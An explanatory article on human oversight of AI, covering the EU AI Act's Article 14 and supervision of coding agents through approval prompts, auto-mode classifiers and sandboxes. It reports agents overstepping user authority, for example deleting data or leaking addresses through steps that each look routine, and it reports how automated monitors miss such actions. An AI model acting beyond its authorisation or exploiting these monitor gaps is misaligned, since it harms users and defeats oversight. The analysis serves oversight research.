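The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for certain decisions about jobs, education and credit, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk category probably includes mammography software but not the shop's warranty assistant.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the people responsible must be able to:

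- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

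None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation's stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

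Awareness of automation bias alone may offer little protection against it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address the system's design or the setting in which people use it. For example, a hospital could undermine a well-designed program by giving radiologists too little time.

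### Whether the law should require review

The best argument for legally requiring review is that companies may count only their own losses. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage loses a modest profit, but the applicant may lose a home. If the bank uses its own loss as L in the escalation rule, it will review too few refusals. A legal requirement can correct this. It can also protect people in unfamiliar cases, where the system's past calibration may no longer hold, and it ensures that someone has the authority to stop the system.

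But requiring a person to review every decision can cost a lot and prevent few errors. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 claims a day, 1% of its decisions are wrong, and each error costs $200. At $2 per review, checking every claim costs $20,000. Reviewers who catch 15% of the errors prevent $3,000 in losses, and those who catch 90% prevent $18,000, which is still less than the reviews cost. If half of the errors are in the riskiest 1,000 claims, reviewing only those costs $2,000 and prevents $9,000 in losses at the higher catch rate. At the lower rate it prevents only $1,500, so even careful selection doesn't make up for poor reviewing.

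*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change a result. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all. A company may drop other safety checks because it assumes the reviewer will catch any mistakes. Any rule that requires review should therefore also require evidence that reviewers correct errors, such as the share of planted errors they catch.

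Reviewers also need to keep their skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations). When working without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine at their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. Seasonal changes or different patients could explain some of the fall, but a company that automates all of its easy cases should check whether its reviewers can still judge cases unaided.

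Some failures are almost impossible to spot by reviewing decisions one at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who checked each alert could dismiss the false ones, but those checks wouldn't reveal the patients the program had missed.

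## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a single task, whereas a warranty claim ends in one decision. An agent is a language model with tools for actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Suppose one of the shop's programmers asks a coding agent to fix the page where customers file warranty claims. The agent reads the code, rewrites part of it, runs some tests and then asks permission to delete a folder of old test data. The programmer has already clicked "approve" forty times that morning. People pay less attention after many routine requests, which is called approval fatigue, so the programmer's next approval may do little to protect the shop.

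### Five ways to supervise an agent

| Method | What the person decides | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Whether each command or edit may go ahead | Frequent decisions for as long as the agent works |
| Approve a plan | Whether the proposed approach is right | One careful reading before the work starts |
| Set standing permissions | Which kinds of action need no approval | Some thought at the start, then a decision whenever no rule applies |
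| Watch and interrupt | When to step in | Steady attention but few clicks |
| Let a second model check each action | What to do when the check keeps blocking the agent | A few decisions in a long session |

Approving every action takes the most clicks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Instead, a second model approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

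In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can ask for a plan before the agent edits anything, then approve it or say what to change. A plan takes longer to read than a command, but the user has only one plan to review. However, the plan cannot list every command the agent will later choose.

Standing permissions save effort only if people decide in advance which actions to allow, and they tend to write rules that are too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any Python program.

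Many developers combine several methods of overseeing agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

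### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic believes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder played down the difference, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without an interruption.

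Many interruptions had little to do with safety. People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

The agent also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic regards such questions as an important kind of oversight. Yet according to its documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the automatic approval mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. People who turn on this mode may therefore lose some useful questions as well as the routine prompts.

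These figures come from one company's product. People use it overwhelmingly for programming, where they can test the results more easily than in law or medicine. The researchers used Anthropic's own model to rate how complex each task was and classify why the work had stopped, and privacy rules prevented them from reading the sessions to check. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after ten.

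### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared human and automated approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Auto mode is the company's version of the second-model check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

1. Each tester worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts along the way.
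2. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.
4. Anthropic compared those decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the share of dangerous commands stopped by both, by only the testers, by only auto mode, and by neither.

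| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%) and allowed 116. Testers caught only 6 of those 116, so requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%).

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's detection rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

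Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of plans. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to its current documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that have turned it off.

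### How much the comparison proves

The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97% of them. The second model at OpenAI approved 99%, and fatigue cannot explain that rate.

The 39% figure for plans suggests that people engage with them but does not show that plan review catches dangerous actions. A programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or changes too many files. The on-screen choice also differs, since rejecting a plan in Claude Code leads straight to a request for changes.

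The experiment itself is stronger evidence, but its testers were not working on their own code, and approving a destructive command in a temporary environment may have seemed harmless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so attention probably depends on the stakes. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often a programmer would let an agent delete the shop's customer records. Still, programmers protecting their own work would have to catch over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

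The comparison also leaves out harmless commands blocked by mistake. A check that blocked everything would have stopped 100% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless ones auto mode blocked in this experiment.

Anthropic's field data are harder to interpret because the modes were not randomly assigned and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that the company's safety software had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks, since users had to opt in to auto mode at the time and Anthropic advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand.

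Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when the two are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contain serious harm. If the software flags 320 manual sessions and 830 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions contain serious harm, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

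Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

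### What automated checks miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports how often auto mode wrongly allows actions and how often it wrongly blocks them. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

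The first stage is fast and deliberately cautious, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

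The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm, because the agent tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had authorised the action. For example, if the shop's programmer says "clean up the warranty page", that does not authorise the agent to delete customers' photographs, even though the deletion is related to the request. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

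OpenAI reports similar results for its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real use. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the two companies used different test cases, so their results do not show which reviewer is better.

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests where the user's aim was clear but the intended target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Over a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

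Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. Their result suggests that vague instructions are a weak point, and people often give agents vague instructions. However, it does not estimate the miss rate in everyday work, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

Some commands are also impossible to judge from their text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a routine "clean" command for deleting old build files. A separate file defines what the command deletes, so in one project it removes only files that the computer can recreate, while in another it removes the source code. Neither a person nor the classifier can tell which will happen by seeing only the command.

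Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or undo it. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, harm occurred 62.7% of the time with auto mode's usual check and 6.9% with Caper in its place. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. The researchers who designed Caper also built the 102-task benchmark. They ran auto mode with models from other companies, so its harm rates may differ from those of the product customers use.

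### Fewer and better-placed human decisions

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that a system that escalates 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that escalates five. The escalation rule for live decisions therefore also has to account for how each review can make the next one worse.

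The fall in the testers' detection rate gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, with dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the programmer catches 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, the overall rate is 8%. Now suppose a filter shows the programmer only 20 requests, including three-quarters of the dangerous ones. The programmer still catches 17% of the dangerous requests they see, which is about 13% of all the dangerous requests. The filter helps as long as it shows the programmer at least 47% of the dangerous requests, but most dangerous requests still get through.

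Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the ten that a model had passed on, including all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 59.6% of those seven and the second 53.9%, so the shorter list brought no visible improvement. However, eighteen prompts are too few to test fatigue, and some participants may have been happy for the assistant to go beyond the task, for example by calling the airport.

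A third group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These participants blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the resulting requests. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the total time, including setup, was not reliably lower.

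These participants still caught far more than Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Edits and plans come with much more information, which may be another reason people reject plans more often.

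Reviewing a coding agent's finished code does not replace reviewing its actions, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

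### Human review for high-stakes changes

Anthropic recommends auto mode for most work and human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment supports the first recommendation better than the second, because its testers missed most of the obviously dangerous commands. However, it did not test people who sit down to review a single change to a live database, which is different from being interrupted during other work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which is encouraging but self-reported.

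The arrangement also requires a reliable way to recognise high-stakes changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The shop's agent might copy customer addresses into a temporary file to test a form, then upload all its temporary files to a folder it shares with a supplier. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the addresses to the supplier.

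### Limits on what an agent can reach

Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such a limit does not depend on anyone's attention, so it works the same way on the five-hundredth action as on the first. It can also reduce approval prompts. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* describes the sandbox that the company Cursor built for its coding agents. Sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). If a Codex reviewer handles too many mundane requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

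Limits take work to maintain, and they restrict useful actions as well as harmful ones. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. People remove limits that get in the way. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files, the user had let the agent act without asking. Since the paper collected only cases of damage, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

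The three approaches can work together. The shop could give its agent a backed-up copy of the website's code, without customer records or the password to the live site. An automated check would cover any action that reaches outside that copy. The programmer would approve the initial plan, the final release and any irreversible action. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones, few enough for the programmer to review each carefully.
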